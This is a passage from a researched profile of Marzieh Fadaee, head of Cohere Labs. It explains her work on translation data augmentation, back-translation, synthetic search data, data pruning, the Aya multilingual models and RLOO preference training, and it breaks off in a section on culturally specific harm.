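# Marzieh Fadaee: from machine translation research in Amsterdam to head of Cohere Labs

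## Fadaee's career and closest colleagues

Marzieh Fadaee is a computer scientist who has headed Cohere Labs, the research lab of the Toronto company Cohere, since September 2025. Cohere builds and sells large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write, answer questions and translate. Fadaee studies the text used to train these models, how well they work in languages other than English, and how reliably tests rank them.

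Those questions matter to most of the world. According to World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026), there are about 7,159 living languages, and even the most ambitious multilingual models cover about 100. People who use the models only in English rarely notice the gap, and developers who have no sound test in another language won't notice it either.

### Tehran, Amsterdam and Zeta Alpha

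Fadaee earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Sharif University and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Tehran, according to her website. The earliest paper on her publication list, *Automatic WordNet Construction Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2013), is about building a WordNet for Persian. A WordNet is a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. Search systems rely heavily on such databases. Persian already had a few, but those built by hand covered too few words, and those built by programs contained too many mistakes.

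The 2013 method estimates the probability of each possible link between a Persian word and a sense by averaging many random samples from a model that includes prior knowledge. The resulting WordNet had a precision of 90.46%, meaning that about nine in ten of its links were correct. Precision does not count the links a method misses, so this figure alone does not show how much of Persian the WordNet covered. Fadaee kept returning to the problem of using a program to create a resource that English has and another language lacks.

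Fadaee then did her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam's Language Technology Lab, where Christof Monz and Arianna Bisazza advised her. She worked on neural machine translation, in which a neural network learns to translate from sentences paired with their translations. A collection of these pairs is called a parallel corpus, and languages or language pairs with little training text are called "low-resource". Researchers usually measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

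Fadaee defended her thesis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, on 10 November 2020. Its subject is context, the surrounding words from which a reader can often work out what an unknown word means. This is broader than low-resource translation, a common shorthand for the thesis. Fadaee wanted to know what translation models learn from their data, and how to devise contexts that would help them learn more. She was first author of five papers with Monz in those years, and only one is about low-resource translation. The others deal with words that have several meanings, idioms, words that a model finds hard to predict, and translations that change unexpectedly after a trivial edit to the source sentence. Two of the five use German and English, a pair with plenty of available text.

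Before finishing her degree, Fadaee spent the summer of 2018 as an intern on eBay's machine translation team. In October 2019 she joined Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up that makes tools for finding and organising knowledge. She started as a research engineer and later became research lead.

An early result was AI Research Navigator, a search tool for people who could no longer keep up with the AI literature. Fadaee, the first of six authors, described it with Gureenkova and colleagues in *A New Neural Search and Insights Platform for Navigating and Organizing AI Research* (2020). The tool combined keyword search, which finds documents that contain the user's words, with neural retrieval, which uses a neural network to find text with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. Users could look for single sentences or for patterns across many papers, ask a question in plain language, browse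 a map of linked concepts, or search for experts on a subject.

Several of her later papers at Zeta Alpha were about training search engines on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a model rather than written by people. In January 2023, one of these methods reached the top of BEIR, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) for comparing search systems. Fadaee posted the news and announced a new job eight days later.

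### Cohere For AI and Cohere Labs

The job was senior research scientist at Cohere For AI, on Sara Hooker's team. Fadaee became a staff research scientist in January 2025, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, and on 5 September 2025 she announced on Bluesky that she would become head of the lab (Fadaee, 2025). She still held the post on 3 September 2026, when World Summit AI interviewed her ahead of a talk at its October conference. The interview credits her with "a decade researching machine translation" before the promotion, but the translation work on her own timeline runs only from a workshop in October 2014 to her thesis in 2020. After that, she worked on search and multilingual language models.

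She had also become one of the lab's public voices. Her list of talks for 2024 includes a keynote at PyData Amsterdam, a talk at the United Nations Development Programme on digitising low-resource languages, and a talk on why and how to build multilingual models, listed under a Persian title, for a journal club at Sharif.

Cohere Labs grew out of for.ai, a loose collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 so that people new to AI could do research with experienced colleagues. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. According to Cohere Labs, the group returned in June 2022 as Cohere For AI, a dedicated research lab as well as a community, and took its present name in April 2025.

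Cohere Labs still has both its own research staff and an Open Science Community, which anyone can apply to join for free. The community invites engineers, linguists, social scientists and "lifelong learners" as well as researchers. Members work with the staff on research projects, and the lab hosts talks by outside scientists. The lab counts 4,500 members from 150 countries, though that figure is a poor guide to how many of them do research. Participation in Aya, the lab's project for multilingual datasets and models, is a better guide. It drew over 3,000 researchers from 119 countries, according to Fortune (2025). The lab also runs a scholars programme that gives newcomers mentors and computing power, and a grants programme that gives universities and civic institutions free access to Cohere's models.

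The lab publishes its research and releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters. Fadaee's website and BetaKit both describe the lab as non-profit, while its more recent profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes it only as "Cohere's research lab". It is part of Cohere, which investors valued at $6.8 billion in August 2025. Because Cohere sells its own models, that tie matters most when the lab criticises how the industry ranks models, as it did in "The Leaderboard Illusion" in 2025.

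Hooker announced her departure in the summer of 2025 and stayed through September to oversee applications to the scholars programme. In August, Cohere named Joelle Pineau, who had run Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, as its first chief AI officer, in the same announcement as a $500 million funding round. Pineau directs both research and product development, and Cohere confirmed to BetaKit that Cohere Labs would come under her. A 2026 speaker biography from HumanX, a conference organiser, lists her as still overseeing the lab. Fadaee therefore leads it under an executive who is also responsible for products. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has changed what the lab studies, and Cohere did not reply when BetaKit asked about its plans for the lab.

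### Sara Hooker

Hooker managed Fadaee for more than two and a half years, and they wrote many papers together. Hooker spent five years as a research scientist at Google before joining Cohere in 2022 to lead the lab, and later became vice president of research.

Hooker's best-known work without Fadaee is *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay from her Google years. The title refers to a research idea winning because it suits the computers and software of its day, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. Her explanation starts with the economics of chips. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so steadily that a specialised design was a bad investment, and a new chip still cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Machine learning researchers had no say in this, so they took the hardware as given and stopped thinking about it, even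 though it still determined which of their ideas appeared to work.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but training a network means multiplying large matrices, and ordinary processors, which handle instructions one after another, were bad at that. The field took off only after researchers in the 2000s began using graphics chips, which were designed for video games and animation and do many simple calculations at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software also held neural networks back, since LISP and Prolog, the favourite programming languages of AI researchers, suited hand-written logical rules and made neural networks awkward to build.

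Hooker worries that the lottery is getting worse. Chip makers now design for the neural networks that already sell, so ideas that depart from them are at a growing disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that everyone uses for training. As Hooker acknowledges, her argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Her central example is also an idea that eventually succeeded, so it shows that hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but not that it can stop one permanently.

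After leaving Cohere, Hooker acted on this scepticism by founding Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, Cohere's former senior director of inference (the running of trained models), as BetaKit reported in *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. She is its chief executive. By February 2026 the company had raised $50 million in seed funding. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes it as a bet against the industry's belief in ever larger models. Normal training gradually adjusts a model's billions of internal settings, called weights, at great expense and then freezes them. Adaption wants to change the model's behaviour while it answers, without changing the weights. One way is to pick a small add-on model that suits the question, and another is to shift the probabilities the main model uses to choose its words.

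AutoScientist, a product the company has since launched, takes a different approach because it still involves training. It automates the search for good training data and recipes, according to Chowdhry in *Adaption*. That makes training easier for people outside the big labs.

### Julia Kreutzer

Julia Kreutzer, Fadaee's other frequent collaborator, is a senior research scientist at Cohere Labs. Before joining Cohere, Kreutzer earned a doctorate from Heidelberg University and worked at Google Translate in Montreal, according to *Julia Kreutzer*, a profile from Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Kreutzer is an associate industry member. At Cohere, Kreutzer and Fadaee have worked together on Aya and on learning from human feedback. Kreutzer's work without Fadaee includes a cheaper method of human evaluation, in which annotators first judge a few answers from every model, then spend the rest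 of their time on the models still in contention for first place.

The work most relevant to Fadaee's own interests dates from the Google years. Developers of multilingual systems had come to rely on huge text collections that programs gather from the web and sort by language, but hardly anyone had read them. One collection, CCAligned, covers 137 languages, but its developers had tested its sentence pairs by training translation systems for six European languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) therefore had people look at the text.

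They recruited 51 volunteers, together proficient in about 70 languages, and audited 205 single-language portions of five public collections. They took 100 random lines from each portion and marked every line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Where no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. The team wanted an upper bound on quality, so the instructions were lenient, and a translation passed if it conveyed most of the meaning.

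| Collection | Portions audited | Correct lines, every language counting equally | Correct lines, larger languages counting for more | Portions less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

In the sample, 15 of the 205 portions had no correct lines, and 87 (42%) were less than half correct. The two middle columns show how this could go unnoticed. When larger languages count for more, OSCAR looks almost entirely correct, because the bad text is in small languages that barely affect the average. That average doesn't help somebody building a system in one of those small languages.

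The percentages are rough because one person rated each line and some raters did not speak the language. They also do not describe the collections as a whole, because the team deliberately picked many of the smallest portions. But the team did not need precise percentages to find that some portions were worthless. A volunteer needed less than two minutes to go through 100 lines when none of them was in the right language.

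## Making and selecting training data, from Amsterdam to Cohere

Much of Fadaee's research rests on the idea that the choice of training examples can matter more than their number. In 2017 she altered real sentences so that rare words appeared more often. In 2018 she studied back-translation, which makes new training pairs by machine-translating ordinary sentences, and asked which sentences were worth translating. At Zeta Alpha she and her colleagues used a language model to write new examples, and at Cohere she helped test ways of filtering out poor text.

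Altering, translating and generating all produce synthetic data. Discarding adds nothing, so it suits only languages that have text to spare.

### Putting rare words into new sentences

A translation model learns a word from the sentences that contain it, so it handles rare words badly, and a small parallel corpus has many rare words. Fadaee, Bisazza and Monz (2017), in *Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, tackled this by editing the corpus. They took the idea from image recognition, where researchers flip or crop photographs to get extra training examples. Flipping a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but a changed English sentence no longer matches its German translation, so the method has to change both.

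Their own illustration uses the word "motorbike". They gave it in English only, but it is easy to carry through to German:

1. The program lists the rare words, meaning those in the model's 30,000-word vocabulary that occur fewer than 100 times in the corpus. Suppose "motorbike" is one of them.
2. It looks for sentences where a rare word would fit, such as "My sister drives a car", paired with "Meine Schwester fährt ein Auto". Two language models rank the vocabulary for the position of "car". One uses the words before that position and the other uses the words after it. If "motorbike" is in the top 1,000 on both lists, it can replace "car".
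3. The program finds the German word to replace by using word alignments, which are automatic links between each word and its translation. Here "car" is linked to "Auto".
4. For each possible German translation of "motorbike", the program multiplies three probabilities: that "motorbike" translates into this word, that this word translates into "motorbike", and that this word follows "Meine Schwester fährt ein". "Motorrad" should win, which gives the new pair "My sister drives a motorbike" and "Meine Schwester fährt ein Motorrad".

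The new sentence can differ in meaning from the old one, as long as it and its translation still match. The language models are meant to rule out nonsense such as "Alice waters the motorbike" and bad grammar such as "John bought two motorbike". If the program finds no good translation, it drops the sentence.

Fadaee and colleagues tested this on German and English, using a random 10% of the training data (371,000 of 3.9 million sentence pairs) from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation competition. The table gives BLEU scores on the 2016 test set.

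| Training data | Sentence pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 3.9 million | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| 10% sample | 371,000 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| Sample plus back-translation, one synthetic pair per real pair | 731,000 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| Sample plus back-translation, three synthetic pairs per real pair | 1.5 million | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Sample plus unaltered copies of its sentences | 6 million | 15.0 | 12.6 |
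| Sample plus rare-word swaps | 6 million | 15.4 | 13.9 |

The paper's headline figures, both from the last column, are gains of up to 2.9 BLEU over the sample alone and up to 3.2 over back-translation. The 3.2 is the gain over the weaker of the two back-translation set-ups, and the gain over the stronger one is 1.9.

To check whether the rare words were responsible for the gain, Fadaee and colleagues also added unedited copies of the sentences they had picked for editing. In all six tests, this repetition alone produced more than half of the gain. The swaps added another 0.4 to 1.3 BLEU.

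The swaps did help with rare words, though. The model trained on swaps produced about three times as many of the rare words in the reference translations as the model trained on the sample alone. One German test sentence describes a tunnel 90 centimetres wide, which the sample-only model translated as "the wine consists of about 1,20 m and 90 of the canal". The other model got "centimetres" right after training on sentences that included a speed limit of five centimetres per hour, so even absurd sentences can help a model learn a word. Some swaps produced broken phrases, such as "free yearly charge" for "free of charge", but this noise seemed to do little harm.

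A bigger concern is that the results may not carry over to languages that lack data. The language models behind the swaps had trained on 3.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 0.9 billion of German, far more text than most low-resource languages have. German and English are also closely related, so replacing one word with one word works more often than it would in many other pairs. The experiment is good evidence for languages with plenty of text and few translations, but only weak evidence for those short of both.

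### Choosing sentences to back-translate

Back-translation, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes training data from text that nobody has translated. To improve a German-to-English system, you take English sentences written by people, have an English-to-German model translate them, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The German contains mistakes, but it is only the input, and the system still learns to produce English written by people.

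The technique was already common by 2018, but nobody was sure why it worked so well. Fadaee and Monz (2018) tried to explain why in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*. This time they used 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs, so data was not scarce.

They first varied the amount of synthetic data. On the 2017 test set, German-to-English BLEU rose from 28.1 without synthetic data to 30.8 with one synthetic pair for every real one and 31.1 with four, but fell to 23.9 with ten. The quality of the translations made little difference. When Fadaee and Monz trained on half of the corpus and then added the other half, human translations of the added half gave scores only 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU higher than back-translations did.

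They then measured the prediction loss for individual words, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct word a probability close to 100%, and about 4.6, using natural logarithms, when it gives that word a 1% chance. Adding back-translated sentences slightly raised the loss for most words but sharply lowered it for words that had been hard to predict, most of them infrequent.

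That suggested choosing sentences that contained difficult words. Fadaee and Monz kept sentences from the untranslated text if they contained words with an average loss above 5. In the best version, they also checked that the surrounding words resembled a context where the model had predicted the word poorly. For example, if the model did poorly on "Rock" in "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", they wanted more sentences about music, not stones.

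With the same number of synthetic pairs, this version beat random choice by 1.4 to 1.7 BLEU in German-to-English translation. A much cruder rule, choosing sentences with words that occur fewer than 5,000 times, gained 0.6 to 1.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from favouring less frequent words, which anyone can count without training a model.

Both studies became chapters of the 2020 thesis, in which Fadaee argued that simply adding data helps but does not show where the improvement comes from.

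### Having a language model write search queries

Training examples are similarly scarce for search engines. Many search engines work in two stages. A fast keyword method such as BM25 fetches perhaps 1,000 documents, then a slower neural network, called a reranker, moves the best ones to the top. The reranker learns from queries paired with relevant documents, usually from MS MARCO, a collection of more than half a million questions from Microsoft's search engine Bing, for which people picked out relevant passages. Rerankers trained on it do less well on some specialised subjects, and collecting new queries from real users is expensive.

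In 2022, large language models could judge relevance directly, but ranking 1,000 documents with OpenAI's largest model would have cost about $15 per query. *InPars* (Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues, 2022) used a large model only once, to write training data for a smaller one. Fadaee is third of the four authors, who declared equal contributions.

They sampled 100,000 documents from the collection they wanted to search. For each one, they gave GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized OpenAI model, three examples of a document with a matching question and had it write a question for the new document. This cost $100 to $300 in total. They kept the 10,000 pairs in which Curie had given the words of its question the highest average probability. For each question, they also drew one document at random from the BM25 results as an example of an irrelevant document. They trained the reranker on both kinds of pair.

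The next table shows how well the larger of their two rerankers did on three collections. The measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Method | News articles | Wikipedia | COVID-19 research |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.424 | 0.329 | 0.688 |
| Reranker trained on synthetic questions | 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.784 |
| Reranker trained on MS MARCO | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.795 |
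| Reranker trained on MS MARCO, then on synthetic questions | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.847 |

Synthetic questions were much better than nothing, but they didn't replace human data. They helped most as a supplement to human data on an unfamiliar subject, as the COVID-19 column shows. On Wikipedia, they made no real difference to a reranker already trained on MS MARCO. When trained on synthetic questions alone, the smaller reranker did slightly worse than BM25 on the COVID-19 papers.

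When Bonifacio and colleagues skipped the filtering and trained on all 100,000 pairs instead of the top 10,000, the score on MS MARCO fell by four points on a 100-point scale. This is perhaps the clearest case in this line of work of a smaller training set working better than a larger one.

*InPars-v2* (Jeronymo et al., 2023) replaced Curie with GPT-J, an open-weight model, and switched the filtering to a reranker already trained on MS MARCO. Fadaee's publication list places her fourth of seven authors. The average score over the 18 datasets of BEIR rose to 0.545, from 0.539 with the original InPars and 0.533 with no synthetic data. This result topped BEIR in January 2023, but the lead was narrow. A rival system, RankT5, scored 0.536 to InPars-v2's 0.533 on the smaller set of BEIR datasets for which the developers of another system, Promptagator, had reported scores. More usefully, the team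 released its code, data and models, so other researchers could now run the whole method themselves.

An earlier project dealt with languages that had no large search dataset. *mMARCO* (Bonifacio, Jeronymo and colleagues, 2021), on which Fadaee was fifth of seven authors, machine-translated MS MARCO into 13 languages. Search data is convenient to translate because a passage that answers a question in English should still answer it in Portuguese. But when the question and passage are translated separately, "car" can become *carro* in the question and *automóvel* in the passage, and a keyword search then misses the match.

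The team trained one reranker on English only and another on a mixture of nine languages, then tested both on Mr. TyDi, whose questions were not translated. The multilingual model scored 0.551 on average, against 0.532 for the English-only model (the measure averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant result). Scores rose in eight of the ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili, which mMARCO does not contain. The gain is modest, and the English-only model was already good at languages it had not been trained to search.

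The choice of translator could matter far more. In Hindi, the same kind of reranker scored 0.266 on data from Google Translate and 0.035 on data from an open-source translator. But across eight languages, BLEU scores were weakly linked to search quality, so they are only a rough guide to how useful a translator's output will be as training data.

### Throwing text away

At Cohere For AI, Fadaee turned to the problem of having too much text. Developers train large language models on web pages and use simple rules to remove rubbish, such as repetitive text. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could also score the quality of each remaining piece. Fadaee is the fourth of the six authors.

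They compared three scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average prediction loss over the text's tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. The second score, EL2N, measures how far a model's predictions early in training are from the actual text. The third, memorisation, measures how much of the next 32 tokens a model reproduces exactly when given the 32 before them. For each score, they kept the top, middle or bottom of the ranking and trained models from scratch on that part.

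Ranking text by perplexity and keeping the middle of the ranking worked best. A small model trained on the middle 50% predicted unseen web text 0.97% better than one trained on everything, and a model trained on the middle 30% did 0.80% better. Ranking by EL2N or memorisation worked about as well as discarding text at random. Keeping only the most predictable text gave poor results, probably because a model learns little from it.

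Removing 70% of the data without hurting performance is a striking result, but it saves less computation than it seems to. The small models all trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 30% of the text went over it about 14 times instead of four. The best ranking also came from a model with 52 billion parameters, while the model trained on the selected data had only 124 million. When the team repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ranking by perplexity still gave the best results, with gains of up to 1.5%, but random removal also did well.

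When Marion and colleagues trained some of the models further on six tasks from GLUE, an English benchmark, EL2N rather than perplexity produced the highest score on every task, although no single amount of pruning was best for all six. A model that predicts web text better is evidently not always more useful after further training, and the case for perplexity over its rivals is weaker than the first results suggest.

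It is also doubtful that the recipe suits small languages. Marion and colleagues cite earlier work on images, which found that it is best to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce.

### Low-resource languages in 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are tiny or obsolete by today's standards, but researchers still use back-translation. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) tried it on small chat models with only 1,000 sentence pairs and 40,000 untranslated sentences in each language. They tested it mainly on Odia, a language of eastern India, and Swahili.

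They compared three uses of the untranslated text. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict it. In self-distillation, the model translates it and trains on its own translations as the right answers. In back-translation, the model's translations are the input and the original text is the right answer. From English into Odia, a model trained on the 1,000 pairs alone scored 42 on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. Continued pretraining raised this to 59 and back-translation to 66, or 73 when the model compared several candidate translations and chose one. Training on ten times as many real pairs, with no untranslated text, gave a score of only 64.

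Self-distillation collapsed, and 99% of the model's supposed Odia translations contained no Odia script. A weak model that learns from its own output reinforces its mistakes. In 2018 Fadaee and Monz had found that training on machine-written output helped, though less than back-translation. Their model, however, was already a good translator.

The choice of text mattered here too. Doubling the untranslated Odia and English to 80,000 sentences each raised the score by less than two points, while replacing the original 40,000 with the same number from a general web collection lowered it by 13. Part of that gap is because the original sentences came from the same source as the test, but training on them also gave slightly better results than training on another collection, even on that collection's own test. The comparison of the three methods covers only two languages and one small model, so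 larger models may behave differently. Back-translation also needs some real pairs to start from, and without any, the Odia score was 23.

Fadaee's own recent work looks at what translation leaves out. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the last of six authors, studies the translated prompts (requests to a chatbot) that developers often use to train multilingual models. Even a perfectly translated prompt can still reflect the culture it came from, as a question about Thanksgiving dinner does. The team therefore had a language model rewrite prompts in 12 European languages to sound more natural, fit the local culture or be more difficult, and then had it answer them.

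On a test of knowledge in many languages, a model trained on plain translations scored 52.5%. More natural wording raised this only to 53.1%, while cultural adaptation raised it to 57.9%. The problem was therefore mostly what the prompts asked about. The method still needs a model that already knows the language reasonably well, and Mora and colleagues accept that it will not work from a "cold start".

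Fadaee makes a similar argument in her 2026 interview with World Summit AI. She recommends machine-translated data as "a really good starting point" for many languages, but expects developers to outgrow it. She warns against relying on synthetic data uncritically. A recipe that worked six months ago "might not work right now", she says, and teams that never recheck how they generate their data often discover the problems much too late.

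## Building and aligning multilingual models at Cohere

Calling a model "multilingual" can mean that it reads and writes many languages (coverage), answers equally well in all of them (equality), or gives answers that suit the norms of the people who speak them (cultural fit). A model might write passable Hausa but be far worse at arithmetic in Hausa than in English, or be equally good at arithmetic in both but recommend a gift that would offend a Nigerian host. The first Aya model, in 2024, was mainly an attempt at coverage. Since then, Fadaee and her colleagues have given up some coverage to work on equality and cultural fit.

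### Fadaee's argument about scale

In her September 2026 interview with World Summit AI, Fadaee argued that larger models alone will not serve most of the world's languages well. She based this on her observation that nearly every leading lab judges a model's intelligence by how well it does in English.

She then argues that languages carry different knowledge and "are not just wrappers around intelligence". People record their history and customs in their own languages, so a model that learns mostly from English misses part of what humanity knows. This is plausible, but one result from her own lab complicates it. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of small multilingual models, tests them on everyday questions about 16 countries and regions, such as what Algerian school cafeterias commonly serve. The models did better when asked in English than in the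 local language, especially for Africa and South Asia. English text may contain much of this local knowledge, or the models may be too weak in the local language to draw on what they have learned.

Fadaee also argues that scale does not close the gap. She accepts that larger models gain real abilities, but calls the belief that scaling solves everything the biggest misconception in the field. In her view, developers have to build diversity into their data, tests and choice of annotators.

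She concludes that global AI needs open research. Computing power is concentrated in a few places, but knowledge of languages and cultures is spread around the world, and open projects let people with that knowledge contribute. She also thinks openness makes AI safer and more accountable, and regrets that labs have become more closed in the last couple of years. Her conclusion about global AI depends on an extra assumption, because a closed company could also hire speakers of 100 languages. Openness matters most if companies won't pay for work on languages that bring in little money.

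One objection is that large models keep improving in small languages anyway. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. It tested how models respond to safe and dangerous requests in ten African languages and in English translation. For handling risk, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Tiny Aya Global, which Cohere Labs designed for equality between languages, scored 49.0 and 79.6. Luna's writing was weaker in the African languages than in English (86.2 against 99.0), but still better than Tiny Aya's writing in English (74.8). The two models differ in much more than size, and the judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna, but these caveats are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

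The evidence on grammar is more favorable to Fadaee. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) used pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differ in one inflected word, correct in one sentence and wrong in the other. They counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The largest models from six open-weight families averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most web text, but only 65% in the 36 with the least.

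In those 36 languages, Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, scored 68.6%, and Tiny Aya, with about a ninth as many, scored 62.1%. The gap was wider, 88.2% to 74.1%, in the 20 languages with a moderate amount of text. A larger model therefore seems to help most when there is some text to learn from. The 36 languages include Gothic, an extinct language with no practical need for a chatbot, and the study left out the largest commercial models, but it supports Fadaee's claim for languages with almost no text. For the ten languages in AfriGuard, the better argument for small models is that people can run them cheaply, privately and offline.

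### Aya and its volunteers

Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by training it on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. When Cohere For AI began the Aya project in 2023, nearly all such data was in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) describes how volunteers produced more in other languages. Fadaee was one of its three corresponding authors.

The team built a website where anyone fluent in a language could write a request and an answer, correct existing examples, or rate other people's work. Volunteers earned points and could see their place on a leaderboard. About 46% used the site on a phone. At first they could log in only through Discord, a chat service, but the team added Google login after learning that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries.

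The site had 2,997 registered users, and the project produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, short of the 101 the team had aimed for. Some languages received too few contributions, while Wolof, which was not on the original list, received enough for the team to add it. The volunteers were unrepresentative of each language's speakers. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, about 68% were men, and 59% of the contributions came from Asia.

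The model followed in the same month, described in *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), on which Fadaee was 15th of 17 authors. The team started from mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, because it already covered 101 languages, more than any other open model of its kind. mT5 did not cover Wolof, so the team had to leave out the Wolof examples.

The volunteers' work made up only about 0.1% of the 203 million training examples. The rest came mainly from machine translation and from templates that turn older datasets into requests and answers. To give the human examples more weight, the team tried drawing between 10% and 25% of the training data from them, which meant repeating each one at least a dozen times.

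The most informative comparison is with mT0x, which the team also built from mT5 but trained on an older collection of instruction data, extended to the same 101 languages. Aya did 13.1% better on tasks with fixed answers and 11.7% better on tasks that required writing, and human judges preferred its answers 75% of the time. Better training data probably explains most of the gain. Aya also beat BLOOMZ, a model with 176 billion parameters, on most tasks.

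Those results are less informative about small languages. The human judges worked in seven languages, including English, French and Russian, all of which have plenty of written text. Together, the tests covered 99 languages, but most individual tasks covered only 10 to 15. Üstün and colleagues won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The lab then reduced the number of languages. A model of fixed size has limited capacity, so its performance in each language tends to drop as developers add more, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the Aya team concluded that covering so many languages was hurting performance and chose to cover fewer languages better. Aya 23 (2024), whose paper Fadaee also co-wrote, came in versions with 8 billion and 35 billion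 parameters and covered 23 languages. It left out nearly 80 languages that the first model had included.

### Preference training and "Back to Basics"

Instruction data gives a model good answers to copy, while preference training adjusts it towards answers that people rate higher. People usually compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how highly people would score an answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

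If every answer to an easy question scores well, a high score doesn't show that an answer is unusually good. The training program therefore subtracts a baseline, the score it would expect, from each answer's score. The difference is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method at the time, trains an extra neural network to estimate the baseline, which takes a lot of memory and careful tuning.

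*Back to Basics* (2024), by Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, showed that a much simpler method works better. Fadaee's publication list puts her fourth among the authors, who also include Kreutzer and Hooker. The method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), has the model write several answers to the same request and compares each with the average of the others. With k answers and rewards R₁ to Rₖ, the advantage of answer i is:

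Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + Rₖ − Rᵢ) / (k − 1)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For the last answer, the baseline is the average of the other three rewards, which is 0.4, so its advantage is 0.4. The first answer has a baseline of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.4. The middle two have advantages of about −0.13 and 0.13. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Because an answer's own reward is not part of its baseline, the baseline reduces noise without biasing training. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

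Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RAFT. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and RAFT generates several answers and trains only on the best. RLOO beat all three in tests on summaries and dialogue. To explain this, they proposed that PPO's safeguards against unstable training were designed for systems that start from nothing, whereas a language model already writes well before preference training begins. The tests were in English, so they could not show whether the advantage holds in other languages.

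Kreutzer had worked on the same problem in translation. In 2018, Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler collected human ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as rewards for a translation system. This improved the system by more than one BLEU point. Ratings on a five-point scale were easier to learn from than choices between two translations, although choosing between two outputs later became the usual format for feedback on chatbots.

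Training a model to be a good assistant can damage its grasp of small languages. Chen and Jumelet compared models before and after post-training, which includes instruction and preference training. Average accuracy on their grammar test fell from 65.3% to 62.5% in the languages with the least text and from 97.9% to 94.5% in those with the most. The models' margin over the 50% expected from guessing shrank by about 18% in the first group and 7% in the second. Part of the drop may come from the test, which used a chat format only for the post-trained models. The Tiny Aya team kept preference training to a minimum, partly to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned.

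### Harm that depends on the culture

Preference training also depends on whose preferences it uses. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian, Ermis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global harm from local harm. A request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous anywhere, while an insult based on caste could do serious harm in India, though an annotator who knows nothing about caste might let it pass. Fadaee is sixth of the paper's seven authors.

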